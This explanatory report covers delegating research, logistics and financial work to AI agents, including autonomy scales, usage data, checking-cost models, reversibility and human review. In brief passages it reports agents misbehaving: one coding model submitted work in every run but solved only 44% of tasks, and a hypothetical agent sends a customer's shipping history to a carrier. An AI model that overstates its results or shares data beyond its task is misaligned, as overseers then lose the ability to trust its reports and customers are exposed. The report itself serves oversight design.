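# Which research, logistics and financial tasks to hand to AI agents first, and when an agent may act without review

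## What is handed over, and where people still check

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, often a long series of them, such as querying a database, sending a message or placing an order. An ordinary chatbot leaves those actions to its user. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, grew more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026. Software developers were the first to use agents, but researchers, freight planners and financial analysts can now hand over much of their work too. Their employers have to decide which tasks to start with and which results a person should still check.

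Suppose a manufacturer emails a freight broker to ask what it would cost to move twelve pallets from Rotterdam to Milan by Friday. The broker's agent reads the email, looks up carriers' rates, adds a margin and replies with a price. Giving the agent this task, together with the authority to carry it out, is delegation. The authority can be wider than the broker realises. An instruction to "quote competitively", for example, leaves the agent to set the margin. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of delegation failures, points out that people often give agents vague instructions, which leave many of the decisions about how to do the work to the agent.

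The broker can keep a person involved through approval, audits or escalation. Approval means that a person reviews each action before it takes effect, as when a pricing clerk reads every quote before it goes out. In an audit, a person reviews a sample of finished work after it has taken effect. For example, the quotes go out unread, and on Friday a manager checks 20 of the week's 400. Escalation means that the agent passes a case to a person, for instance because the pallets turn out to hold lithium batteries, which the rate tables don't cover. Approval can stop a bad quote. An audit comes too late for that, but it can show that the agent has been leaving out the fuel surcharge since Tuesday.

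Companies mix these methods. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that run agents in live or pilot use. Two of the teams, one of which automates clinicians' requests for insurance approval, use a second model to score its confidence in each output. Experts review the low-scoring outputs, which is escalation, and a random sample of the high-scoring ones, which works much like an audit. On another team, the agent only recommends fixes for failing computer systems, and engineers carry them out.

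What the person reviews also matters. Reading a quote can reveal a wrong price, but it won't reveal that the agent sent the customer's shipping history to a carrier while preparing it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in a survey of 203 software developers in August and September 2026. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited their agents' actions. The developers reported their own habits, and Wu and colleagues did not intend the sample to be representative.

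### Splitting the work into steps

Organisations rarely hand over a whole job to an agent at once. In 16 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the team had set the sequence of steps in advance and the agent worked within it. In their survey, 68% of agents in use ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. These figures date from 2025 and the limits have probably loosened since, but looking at individual steps is still the right way to see what is handed over and where people check.

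In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and divided them into tools that read data, tools that reason about it and tools that change something in the outside world. The table below applies the same division to research, logistics and financial analysis.

| | Reading | Reasoning | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Searching the literature; extracting figures from papers | Choosing the question; analysing data; judging whether the result holds | Usually nothing until someone publishes or uses the result |
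| Logistics | Tracking shipments | Working out a quote; deciding what to do about exceptions, such as a late truck or a missing customs form | Sending the quote; booking a carrier; purchasing |
| Financial analysis | Retrieving filings, prices and ledger entries | Reconciliation (matching two sets of records that should agree); modelling; recommendation | Making a payment or placing a trade |

Research stays mostly in the first two columns. A wrong figure in a literature review sits in a document until somebody relies on it, so there is usually time to find it. But some of the reasoning can't be checked against a known answer, such as whether a question was worth asking. Logistics reaches the third column quickly. Once the customer accepts a quote, the broker has to honour the price or lose the customer's trust, and a booked truck may cost money to cancel.

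Financial analysis involves many steps of reading and reasoning before a single step that moves money. An early error can affect every later step. If an agent retrieves last year's debt figure instead of this year's, the financial model and the recommendation may both look orderly, and a person who reviews only the recommendation has little reason to object. It is therefore more useful to decide which steps to hand over than whether to hand over financial analysis as a whole. For example, a company can let an agent retrieve filings unsupervised and still require a person's signature on every payment.

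### Five levels of autonomy

The best-known vocabulary for how much a person stays involved comes from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and it names five levels after the user's role in each. It illustrates all five with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

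1. Operator. The user plans and runs the project. The agent helps when called on: it suggests search terms, summarises a report the user has open, or completes a line of analysis code.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user might hand over the reading but keep the hypotheses and the data analysis, and can take over the agent's share at any time.
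3. Consultant. The agent plans and does the work, and comes back for advice on which literature to explore or whether its references are reliable. The user can comment and request changes but may have no way to take over directly.
4. Approver. The agent shows its plan without waiting for comments. It stops only when it cannot proceed, for example because it lacks a password, or when it reaches a consequential action that needs the user's consent. The user can specify such actions beforehand.
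5. Observer. The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and switch the agent off, and has no other control.

On this scale, the clerk who approves each freight quote and the colleague who receives the lithium batteries are both approvers. A broker who only audits has become an observer. Graded scales like this long predate AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, beginning with Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined.

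Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow, simple task. They suggest the operator level for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver level for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little damage. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and on tasks where a person's involvement demonstrably makes the result worse.

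Real products often span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents, as their makers described them at the end of 2025. Chat assistants were mostly at levels one to three, and browser agents at four or five. On business platforms, a person configures the agent closely at first, but it may then run at levels three to five, triggered by a new email or a database change, with nobody watching. Products that asked for approval did so only for some actions. Some command-line tools required confirmation before editing files or running commands, while some browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

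When Wu and colleagues piloted the scale for their survey, participants found the options difficult and slow to interpret, so the researchers replaced it with a plain five-point rating. A single scale also combines judgments that people make separately. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) distinguished between how much work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved and who should have authority over consequential decisions. For example, a broker might let an agent do all the work on a quote but still insist on setting the price.

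### What the usage data show

The most detailed public measurement of how much people delegate is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It draws on two sources. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface through which other companies build agents on Anthropic's Claude models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as one database query or one sent email. Claude itself classified each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. It estimated the field of work, the safeguards in place and whether a person was involved, and it scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions.

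In the sample of tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Nearly half of all calls were in software engineering, and every other field, including finance, accounted for at most a few percent.

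These figures are reassuring but should be read with care. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, it had sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so they treat the estimates of involvement as an upper bound. Involvement also fell as the work got harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. And the share of irreversible calls is a poor guide to the share of irreversible tasks. A freight agent that makes thirty lookups and then sends one quote takes an irreversible action on every job, even though only about 3% of its calls are irreversible.

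The same distinction matters for finance. Pan and colleagues counted systems and found that 44% of the deployed agents in their survey served finance and banking, though respondents could name several fields for each agent. Anthropic counted calls and found that only a few percent were in finance. A coding agent that edits files all day makes a great many calls, so finance may well have plenty of agents that each make comparatively few.

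In the Claude Code data, experienced users let the agent act without approval more often, but they also interrupt it more. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by about 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but its researchers note that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. They also warn that the pattern may not carry over to other fields. Code is comparatively easy to run and test, whereas checking an agent's work in finance, law or medicine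 may take significant effort.

The study is also limited to one provider, from late 2025 to early 2026. The researchers saw each tool call from other companies' agents separately, so they could not determine what a series of actions accomplished together or whether somebody reviewed the result later. They also could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered were real.

Most later studies of related measures point towards more delegation. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual users gave to Codex. The share of users who handed over at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, though the sample includes only people who let OpenAI train on their data. Stein, whose data span many providers, found that tools for taking action grew from 27% of downloads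 in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Downloads are only a rough guide to what agents do. Most of these tools served medium-stakes work such as editing files, which helps explain why agents can act so much yet make so few irreversible calls. Stein singled out financial transactions as the high-stakes exception that was growing fast.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. If research follows the same pattern, people will keep choosing the question for longer than they keep doing the search or the analysis. How often people step in also depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took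 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session with the same output had one human prompt.

These practices don't provide a rule for deciding what to review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while differences between the 11 activities accounted for only 2.1%. Much of the variation remained unexplained, but cautious and relaxed developers evidently treat the same task quite differently. An organisation that wants consistent decisions about review has to base them on something other than the developer's temperament.

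Proposals differ on which property of a task should decide whether a person reviews it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework, allows agents at its middle level to act if a person approves, if the action can be reversed, or if a safeguard limits the damage. Others would start with work that takes little effort to check, or release only work that has passed a measured test. Still others want to keep human approval, as some regulators demand. Their critics respond that approval catches too few errors, a claim researchers tested in August 2026.

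## The case for starting with work that is cheap to check

Some researchers argue that agents should first be given tasks whose results are easy to check, even if the tasks themselves are hard. A freight planner might need an afternoon to work out a route for 60 deliveries that meets every customer's time window, but a short script can confirm in a second that a proposed route does so. A forecast of whether a supplier will still be solvent in two years takes ten minutes to write, but nobody can check it today. An agent may get either task wrong, but the planner can find a mistake in the route before the truck leaves.

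*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes rules for delegation among people and agents. Under one rule, "contract-first decomposition", a person or agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator keeps splitting the task until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test.

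Nobody can directly check the answer to whether to buy a small haulage company, but some of the work behind it can be checked. An agent can extract five years of revenue from the company's accounts, which a colleague can compare with the originals, and calculate growth rates, which a spreadsheet can recompute. A person still judges the price. Splitting the work this way also means negotiating, specifying and verifying each part, which Tomašev and colleagues count as overhead. They accept that this overhead may exceed the value of a short, predictable, low-stakes task.

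The economic case for this order is that checking is becoming the scarce part of the work. In the model set out in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of having an agent do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the cost of checking depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. An organisation can safely hand over a task if the agent does it for less than a person's wage and checking the result costs no more than the organisation is willing to spend. Tasks that meet only the first condition fall into what the paper calls the "runaway risk zone", where agents are cheap to use but their work is too expensive to check. Tasks that agents can't yet do cheaply stay with people. The shortage of checking may already be affecting programming. According to MIT Sloan's account of the paper, reviewing code line by line is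 becoming less workable, and the code often ships anyway.

On this view, people don't need to understand how an agent reached its answer as long as they can check the answer. Machine-checked mathematical proofs are the clearest case. Catalini and colleagues also think that chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code were the first AI products to catch on because users could judge their results in seconds.

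Early products may instead have succeeded because the models were good at those tasks, not because users could check the results. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, because training needs a way to score attempts. If this is right, agents will also make the fewest errors on tasks that are easy to check, which is another reason to start with them.

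### Comparing the cost of three options

Suppose a company has to decide who should do a task and whether to check the result. Let M be the cost of a person doing the work, V the cost of checking it and L the loss if an error gets through. The agent gets the work right with probability p, and the person with probability q. The detection rate, φ, is the share of the agent's errors that the check catches. The expected costs are:

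- Do it yourself: M + (1 − q)L
- Delegate unchecked: (1 − p)L
- Delegate and check: V + (1 − p)[φM + (1 − φ)L]

A company that delegates and checks pays for the check every time. If the agent has made an error, the check catches it with probability φ, and a person redoes the work at cost M. If the check misses the error, the company suffers the loss. The formula leaves out errors in the redone work, good work that the checker wrongly rejects, and the price of running the agent. That price is not always easy to separate from the other costs. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) points out that a cheaper model may need more attempts, more time or more human review.

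Suppose a reconciliation costs $200 to do and $50 to check, and an agent gets it right 90% of the time while a person gets it right 97% of the time.

| Loss from an error | Detection rate | Do it yourself | Delegate unchecked | Delegate and check | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 80% | $203 | $10 | $68 | Delegate unchecked |
| $10,000 | 80% | $500 | $1,000 | $266 | Delegate and check |
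| $10,000 | 30% | $500 | $1,000 | $756 | Do it yourself |

A good check wastes money when an error costs only $100, but saves far more than it costs when an error costs $10,000. If the check catches just 30% of those $10,000 errors, a person should do the reconciliation instead of an agent.

Checking an agent's work is cheaper than delegating without a check whenever V is less than (1 − p)φ(L − M), because each error caught saves the company the loss L but adds the cost M of redoing the work. If the check catches 80% of errors, checking the reconciliation saves money when an error costs more than $825.

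The cost of checking can matter more than the difficulty of the task. In the same example, with the loss still at $10,000 and the detection rate at 80%, suppose the task is harder and the agent fails 20% of the time. Delegating it with a $50 check costs $482, which is still less than the $500 it costs a person to do it. If the agent fails only 10% of the time but a check costs $300, delegating costs $516, so the person should keep the task. Difficulty still matters because it lowers p, and an agent that fails often enough isn't worth checking. But companies can expect p to rise with each new model, while a better model doesn't by itself make the work quicker to check.

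*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, provides the best measurements of what it costs to do a task and to check it. On the 220 tasks analysed most closely, an experienced professional needed an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, to do the work and 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's version. GPT-5, a leading model at the time, was 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professional. Assuming that a professional would review each result and redo the task if it fell short, the advantage shrank to 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, an older model, the professional would have been quicker working alone.

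These models are now well out of date. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human professional's only 39% of the time, and newer models' work would need to be redone much less often. But better models can't remove the limit set by review time. If a professional still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result, even an agent that never made a mistake would speed up the work by a factor of only 3.7. This limit may be somewhat too strict, since the review times come from graders who were comparing several versions of the work and seeing the task for the first time. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues left out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would make careful review more valuable.

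*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, reaches a similar conclusion about research. When verifying a candidate result takes far more resources than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates researchers can verify. If a laboratory can test only 20 compounds a week, it gains little when its agents suggest 2,000 a week instead of 1,000. It would gain more from agents that were better at choosing which 20 to test.

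### Why people may check less than their employer wants

The comparison so far treats the company as one decision-maker that bears every cost. In practice, an analyst does the checking, and the company bears most of the loss when an error gets through. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much of the work to delegate and how much effort to spend checking it. More effort catches more errors, but each additional hour catches fewer than the last. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the work themselves and in how many errors they catch for a given effort.

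Huang and colleagues prove that the worker will do everything by hand, delegate everything unchecked, or delegate everything and check it. For any given level of checking effort, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so if delegating one job is worthwhile, delegating every similar job is too. A worker who delegates half of them gets the average of the payoffs from delegating none and delegating all, which can't be better than the higher of the two.

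As a result, a small difference in the ability to catch errors can change whether someone should delegate. In the reconciliation example with a $10,000 loss, delegating and checking the result becomes cheaper than doing the work yourself once you catch more than about 56% of the agent's errors. Someone who catches 57% should therefore delegate every reconciliation, while a colleague who catches 55% should delegate none.

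The switch is less abrupt under other assumptions. Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises faster and faster as the worker delegates more, such as the difficulty of fitting an agent into an existing routine. Some workers then delegated only part of their work. Most real jobs also mix easy and hard cases, so a manager should expect people to change their habits quickly when a new agent arrives, but not necessarily all at once.

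The model also shows why a rational worker may check too little, even without being lazy or trusting the agent too much. Suppose that an undetected error costs the company $10,000 but costs the analyst the equivalent of $600, in embarrassment and a worse annual review. The analyst bears the full effort of doing and checking the work. For the same reconciliation, if checking catches 80% of errors, the analyst's expected cost is $60 for delegating unchecked, $78 for delegating and checking, and $218 for doing the work by hand. The analyst therefore skips the check, and the company's expected cost is $1,000 instead of the $266 it would be with checking.

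Improving an agent can make the company worse off. In Huang and colleagues' main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If the AI improves to 70%, a worker who is fast but poor at checking may stop doing the work by hand and delegate it unchecked, which lowers the success rate from 75% to 70%. This loss depends on the AI being less reliable than the person. Where agents already outperform their users, unchecked delegation is better than manual work for the company too, although the company may still want more checking than it gets.

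The paper gives one example with real data, from a clinician reading chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of 38 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 cases and spent about a third less time per case. The AI alone matched the experts in 14 cases. These results fit the paper's model, but a difference of two cases for one clinician is very weak evidence. Huang and colleagues present the example as a way to estimate the model's quantities from data, not as a test of the model.

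The obvious remedy is to reward checking directly. In the model, paying workers in proportion to their checking effort leads more of them to check delegated work and fewer of them to lower the quality of the results. Paying more for successful results has mixed effects that depend on the worker's abilities. But employers can only reward checking they can observe, and it is easier for software to record how long a document was open than how carefully someone read it.

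Catalini and colleagues describe the same problem between companies and society. A company that checks its agents carefully pays the whole cost, while other companies share the benefit of the resulting tools and knowledge. If the harm from errors also falls mainly on outsiders, the company has little reason to check. The paper therefore recommends strict liability and mandatory insurance, which would make companies bear more of the losses their agents cause.

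### Work that only looks cheap to check

A quick check is useful only if it can find the errors that matter. Suppose an agent builds a spreadsheet that values a company. The columns add up, the balance sheet balances and the formulas are consistent, so a reviewer approves it after five minutes. But the agent used the number of shares from before a two-for-one stock split, so the value per share is twice what it should be. To find the error, the reviewer would have to look outside the spreadsheet, in the company's latest filing.

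Scientific work has the same problem. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026), checking a paper includes finding the evidence for each central claim, recovering unstated assumptions, confirming that the evidence supports the claims, and judging whether the methods suit the question. An agent can produce a paper that looks right even if its evidence doesn't support its claims and its methods don't suit the question. Every reader who checks the argument also has to reconstruct it, though the author organised it only once.

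Even in software, which people often treat as the standard example of work that is easy to check, counting submissions can make an agent look much more successful than it is. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 runs in which four models attempted 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every run, but an independent check showed that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

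In the three-way comparison, if a reviewer glances at the $10,000 reconciliation for $5 and catches 5% of the errors, the expected cost is $956. That is barely better than no check, and much worse than the $266 for a $50 check that catches 80%. An organisation that ranks tasks by checking cost without measuring the detection rate will favour tasks that its reviewers only glance at.

Using a second AI to check the first can create the same illusion. Checking then seems to take almost no effort, but Catalini and colleagues warn that the two systems may share blind spots. If both agents take the share count from the same outdated database, the second will confirm the first one's mistake.

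Defenders of the view can reply that the spreadsheet was never easy to check, because a check that works includes tracing the inputs to their sources. They also have ways to reduce that work. Under contract-first decomposition, a company would separate extracting the figures from building the model and check each part separately. It could require the agent to give the filing and page number for every input, so that a reviewer could confirm the share count in seconds. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that tamper-proof records of an agent's data sources and tools would make more tasks practical to check. Wei adds that people can do some of the work before the agent starts by preparing answer keys or test cases.

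This reply is convincing when the inputs are wrong, but less so when every input is accurate and the overall result is still wrong. An agent might report the figures for ten comparable companies accurately but choose ten that make the target look like a bargain. To catch that, a reviewer has to know which companies belonged on the list, and finding out may take nearly as long as compiling it. Tomašev and colleagues themselves class open-ended research as hard to verify, requiring either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight.

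### Errors that appear after months

Some errors stay hidden for months, no matter how carefully people check the work. A credit analysis can look sound until the borrower defaults. A literature review that misses an important trial can mislead a research team for a year.

Catalini and colleagues include this delay in their definition of checking cost. They multiply the checker's wage by the time until the true outcome is known, then divide by the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some coding errors within milliseconds, while a venture capital fund may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. The delay raises the cost even if the review takes an hour, because someone remains responsible for a possible error the whole time. Experience lowers the cost because experts can foresee some outcomes, but experts also charge more. If their wages rise faster than their skill at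 checking, using them raises the cost.

Companies risk settling for early signs of success. A freight agent that always chose the carrier with the lowest rate would improve the monthly figures before the claims for damaged goods arrived. Catalini and colleagues point to the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 financial crisis and to thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. People caused both disasters without AI, but agents can produce far more work than people before the results of the earliest tasks come in.

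Agents can also repeat the same error many times. If a freight agent leaves a $40 fuel surcharge out of each of 400 accepted quotes a week, the broker loses $16,000 if someone notices after one week and $208,000 if someone notices after 13. The three-way comparison doesn't account for this because it is applied to each task separately, and with only $40 at stake on each quote, it would lead the broker to check none of them. Checking a few quotes on the first day would be well worth it, since catching the error once allows the broker to correct every later quote.

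The simplest reply is to count work with long-delayed errors as hard to check and put it late in the order. This is consistent, but it helps only if the company knows beforehand how long errors take to appear, which it may not know for a new type of task.

Tomašev and colleagues accept that some errors will emerge after a task is considered finished. Under their proposal, whoever takes on the task deposits money before starting. If the client challenges the work within an agreed period, a panel of human experts or AI agents can decide who keeps the deposit. Otherwise, the work counts as successful. An error found after that period still lowers the agent's reputation score, which makes it harder for the agent to win new work.

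These measures would give agent providers a reason to be careful and would compensate clients for errors they find in time, but they wouldn't reveal errors any sooner. A 30-day dispute period doesn't help with a loan that defaults in month 18, and a lower reputation score doesn't repay the lender. Insurance, which Catalini and colleagues favour, could cover such late losses and would encourage companies to check more at the start. But to set a premium, an insurer has to estimate how often an agent makes errors that take 18 months to appear, and agents change so quickly that the one it has data on may no longer be in use.

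## The case for starting with actions that can be undone

Organizations can also choose the first tasks by considering what happens when the agent makes a mistake. An agent can book meeting rooms without review even if it picks the wrong room one time in ten, because a colleague can change the booking in a minute. It probably shouldn't send payments abroad without review, even if it errs only once in a thousand payments, because the bank may be unable to recover the money. On this view, an agent may act without review where people can reverse its mistakes and the system caps the loss.

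Ranking tasks by whether they can be undone gives a different order from ranking them by how easy they are to check. A clerk can compare a supplier's bank details with the invoice in seconds, but money sent to the wrong account may be gone for good. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's steel prices today, but a draft does no damage while it sits in a folder. Starting with reversible actions therefore means handing over the forecast before the payment, even though the payment is easier to check.

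The main advantage of starting with actions that can be undone is that a company doesn't need to know how often the agent errs. Error rates change with every new model and are hard to estimate for a new task. By contrast, the purchasing department can call a supplier to find out whether it accepts cancellations, and the answer doesn't depend on the model. The company can also learn what an agent gets wrong with little harm, because it can reverse the mistakes.

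Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. An agent that needs approval for a payment must therefore ask before sending it. But Shi and DiFranzo don't want agents to ask at every step, because constant requests tire people, who then approve without much thought.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers: those it may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it may never take. In the paper's hospital example, the agent may read charts and compare medication lists alone. It may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order. The paper advises against using an agent at all where its actions are irreversible or high-stakes, so the hospital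 agent is acceptable only because clinicians still perform those steps. Two experienced practitioners advised on the tiers, but nobody has yet tested the tiers in a working system.

### A purchase order, step by step

Suppose a food manufacturer's agent reorders printed cardboard boxes when stock runs low. The company can limit the cost of a mistake in six ways:

1. Read-only access. The agent can look up stock levels, past orders and prices, but it can't change any of them.
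2. Drafts and staging areas. The agent writes the order as a draft. For larger changes, such as updating 500 stock records, it can work in a staging area, a separate copy where nothing affects the live system until someone releases it.
3. Delayed execution. A finished order waits two hours before the system sends it, so a buyer who spots a mistake can cancel it without involving the supplier.
4. Spending limits. The system rejects any order above $2,000 and stops the agent once the day's orders reach $5,000.
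5. Narrow credentials. The agent's login works only for boxes, from three named suppliers, delivered to the company's own warehouse, and it expires at the end of the day.
6. Approval at the irreversible step. A buyer reviews the order just before it commits the company, and not at any earlier stage.

| Stage | How the company undoes a mistake | Who may act |
|---|---|---|
| Reading stock and prices | Nothing to undo | Agent alone |
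| Drafting the order | Delete the draft | Agent alone |
| Waiting in the queue | Cancel it internally | Agent alone; a buyer can stop it |
| Sending it to the supplier | Ask the supplier to cancel | Agent, after a buyer approves |
| Supplier accepts | Negotiate, and perhaps pay a fee | Buyer |
| Goods shipped | Return them and pay the freight; printed boxes may have no resale value | Buyer |

The step that can't be undone varies from case to case. If the supplier allows free cancellation until 5 p.m., the agent can send orders all day and the buyer can review them together at 4:30. A company can therefore pay for reversibility, for example by choosing a slightly more expensive supplier that accepts returns.

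Returning the boxes doesn't fully undo the order, since the company still loses the freight charge and several days. Software engineers call this kind of repair compensation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces its use for agents to the "saga pattern", which database researchers described in 1987. In this pattern, the system divides a long transaction into steps, pairs each with a compensating step, and runs the compensating steps if something fails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all. It requires explicit authorisation for actions that can't be compensated for at all, such as sending an email.

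Few agent systems seem well equipped to undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that the ability to roll back decisions was the rarest capability, and that undoing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Forty clearly described the tools through which agents act, but only six clearly described where an agent stops for a check, and only two clearly described how to recover from a mistake. One person did most of the classification, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Even so, a buyer should ask a vendor to demonstrate the undo function before relying on it.

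### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, includes reversibility in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It launched the framework in January, published version 1.5 in May and updated it in June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

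IMDA's framework lists reversibility among the factors that determine how much harm an agent can do, along with the agent's access to sensitive data and whether it can change records or only read them. Actions that create obligations, such as signing a contract or making a sale, may be hard to reverse. The framework recommends human approval before an agent does anything irreversible, such as making a payment, permanently deleting data or sending a message. It recommends the same for high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action.

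IMDA prefers limits enforced by the system over instructions in the agent's prompt. Researchers have tested whether models ask before taking irreversible actions, but a login that can't make payments prevents them whatever the model does. Some products have such limits built in. For example, Claude Code's auto mode blocks irreversible actions.

In one of the framework's case studies, the automation company Dayos uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest tier, where the agent works without an engineer and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include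 security changes.

Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, goes further and lets an agent run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, set at total base salary plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The transfer limit stops the agent from emptying the account, but it wouldn't by itself reveal that two employees had received each other's salaries. Both companies reported on their own systems and gave no error rates.

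### How much to review

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for how many of an agent's actions a person should review. Let a be the share of actions that go unreviewed and c the cost of reviewing one action. The expected harm from an unreviewed action is h when the agent takes very few of them. It rises as the share grows, because one unreviewed error can cause others: a wrong stock figure, for instance, may lead to ten wrong orders. The number β measures how strongly errors spread in this way. The average cost per action is:

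T(a) = (1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

The first part is the cost of review, and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, β is zero and the total cost changes linearly with a. The company should then review everything if h is greater than c, and nothing if h is smaller.

If errors do spread, the answer may lie in between. Leaving slightly more work unreviewed saves c per action but adds harm of h(1 + 2βa), which is the derivative of the second part. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

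c = h(1 + 2βa), so a* = (c − h)/(2βh)

If the harm h is greater than the review cost c, the result is negative and the company should review everything. If h is no more than c/(1 + 2β), the result is at least 1 and the company should review nothing. With the book's value of β = 1.5, that threshold is a quarter of the review cost.

Darapaneni and colleagues give two examples in which partial review is best. When the harm (h) is 0.8 of the review cost (c), the best unreviewed share is 0.08, so a person should review almost everything. For their low-stakes agent, the best unreviewed share is 0.78. They describe the harm in that case as "a third" of the review cost, but 0.78 corresponds to a ratio of 0.3, and a ratio of exactly one third would give 0.67.

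Under the formula, reversibility can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a review costs $10, β is 1.5, and the agent gets 10% of its orders wrong. If a wrong order costs $80, h is $8 (10% of $80). If the company always notices a wrong order and can correct it for $30, h falls to $3 (10% of $30).

| | Best unreviewed share | Cost per order at that share | Review everything | Review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
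| Errors cost $80 | 8% | $9.92 | $10 | $20 |
| Errors cost $30 to undo | 78% | $7.28 | $10 | $7.50 |

The agent makes errors equally often in both rows, but in the second it can do most of its work unreviewed. The table also suggests that the exact share of work reviewed matters little. Reviewing everything in the first row, or nothing in the second, costs only a few cents more than the optimum, though reviewing nothing in the first doubles the cost. This is fortunate because Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured these quantities for a real agent.

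The model assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a fraction φ, each reviewed action costs c + (1 − φ)h, and the best unreviewed share becomes (c − φh)/(2βh). With $80 errors and reviewers who catch half of them, this share rises from 8% to 25% because review is less worthwhile, even though the agent is no safer. The company's lowest possible cost also rises, from $9.92 to $13.25 per order.

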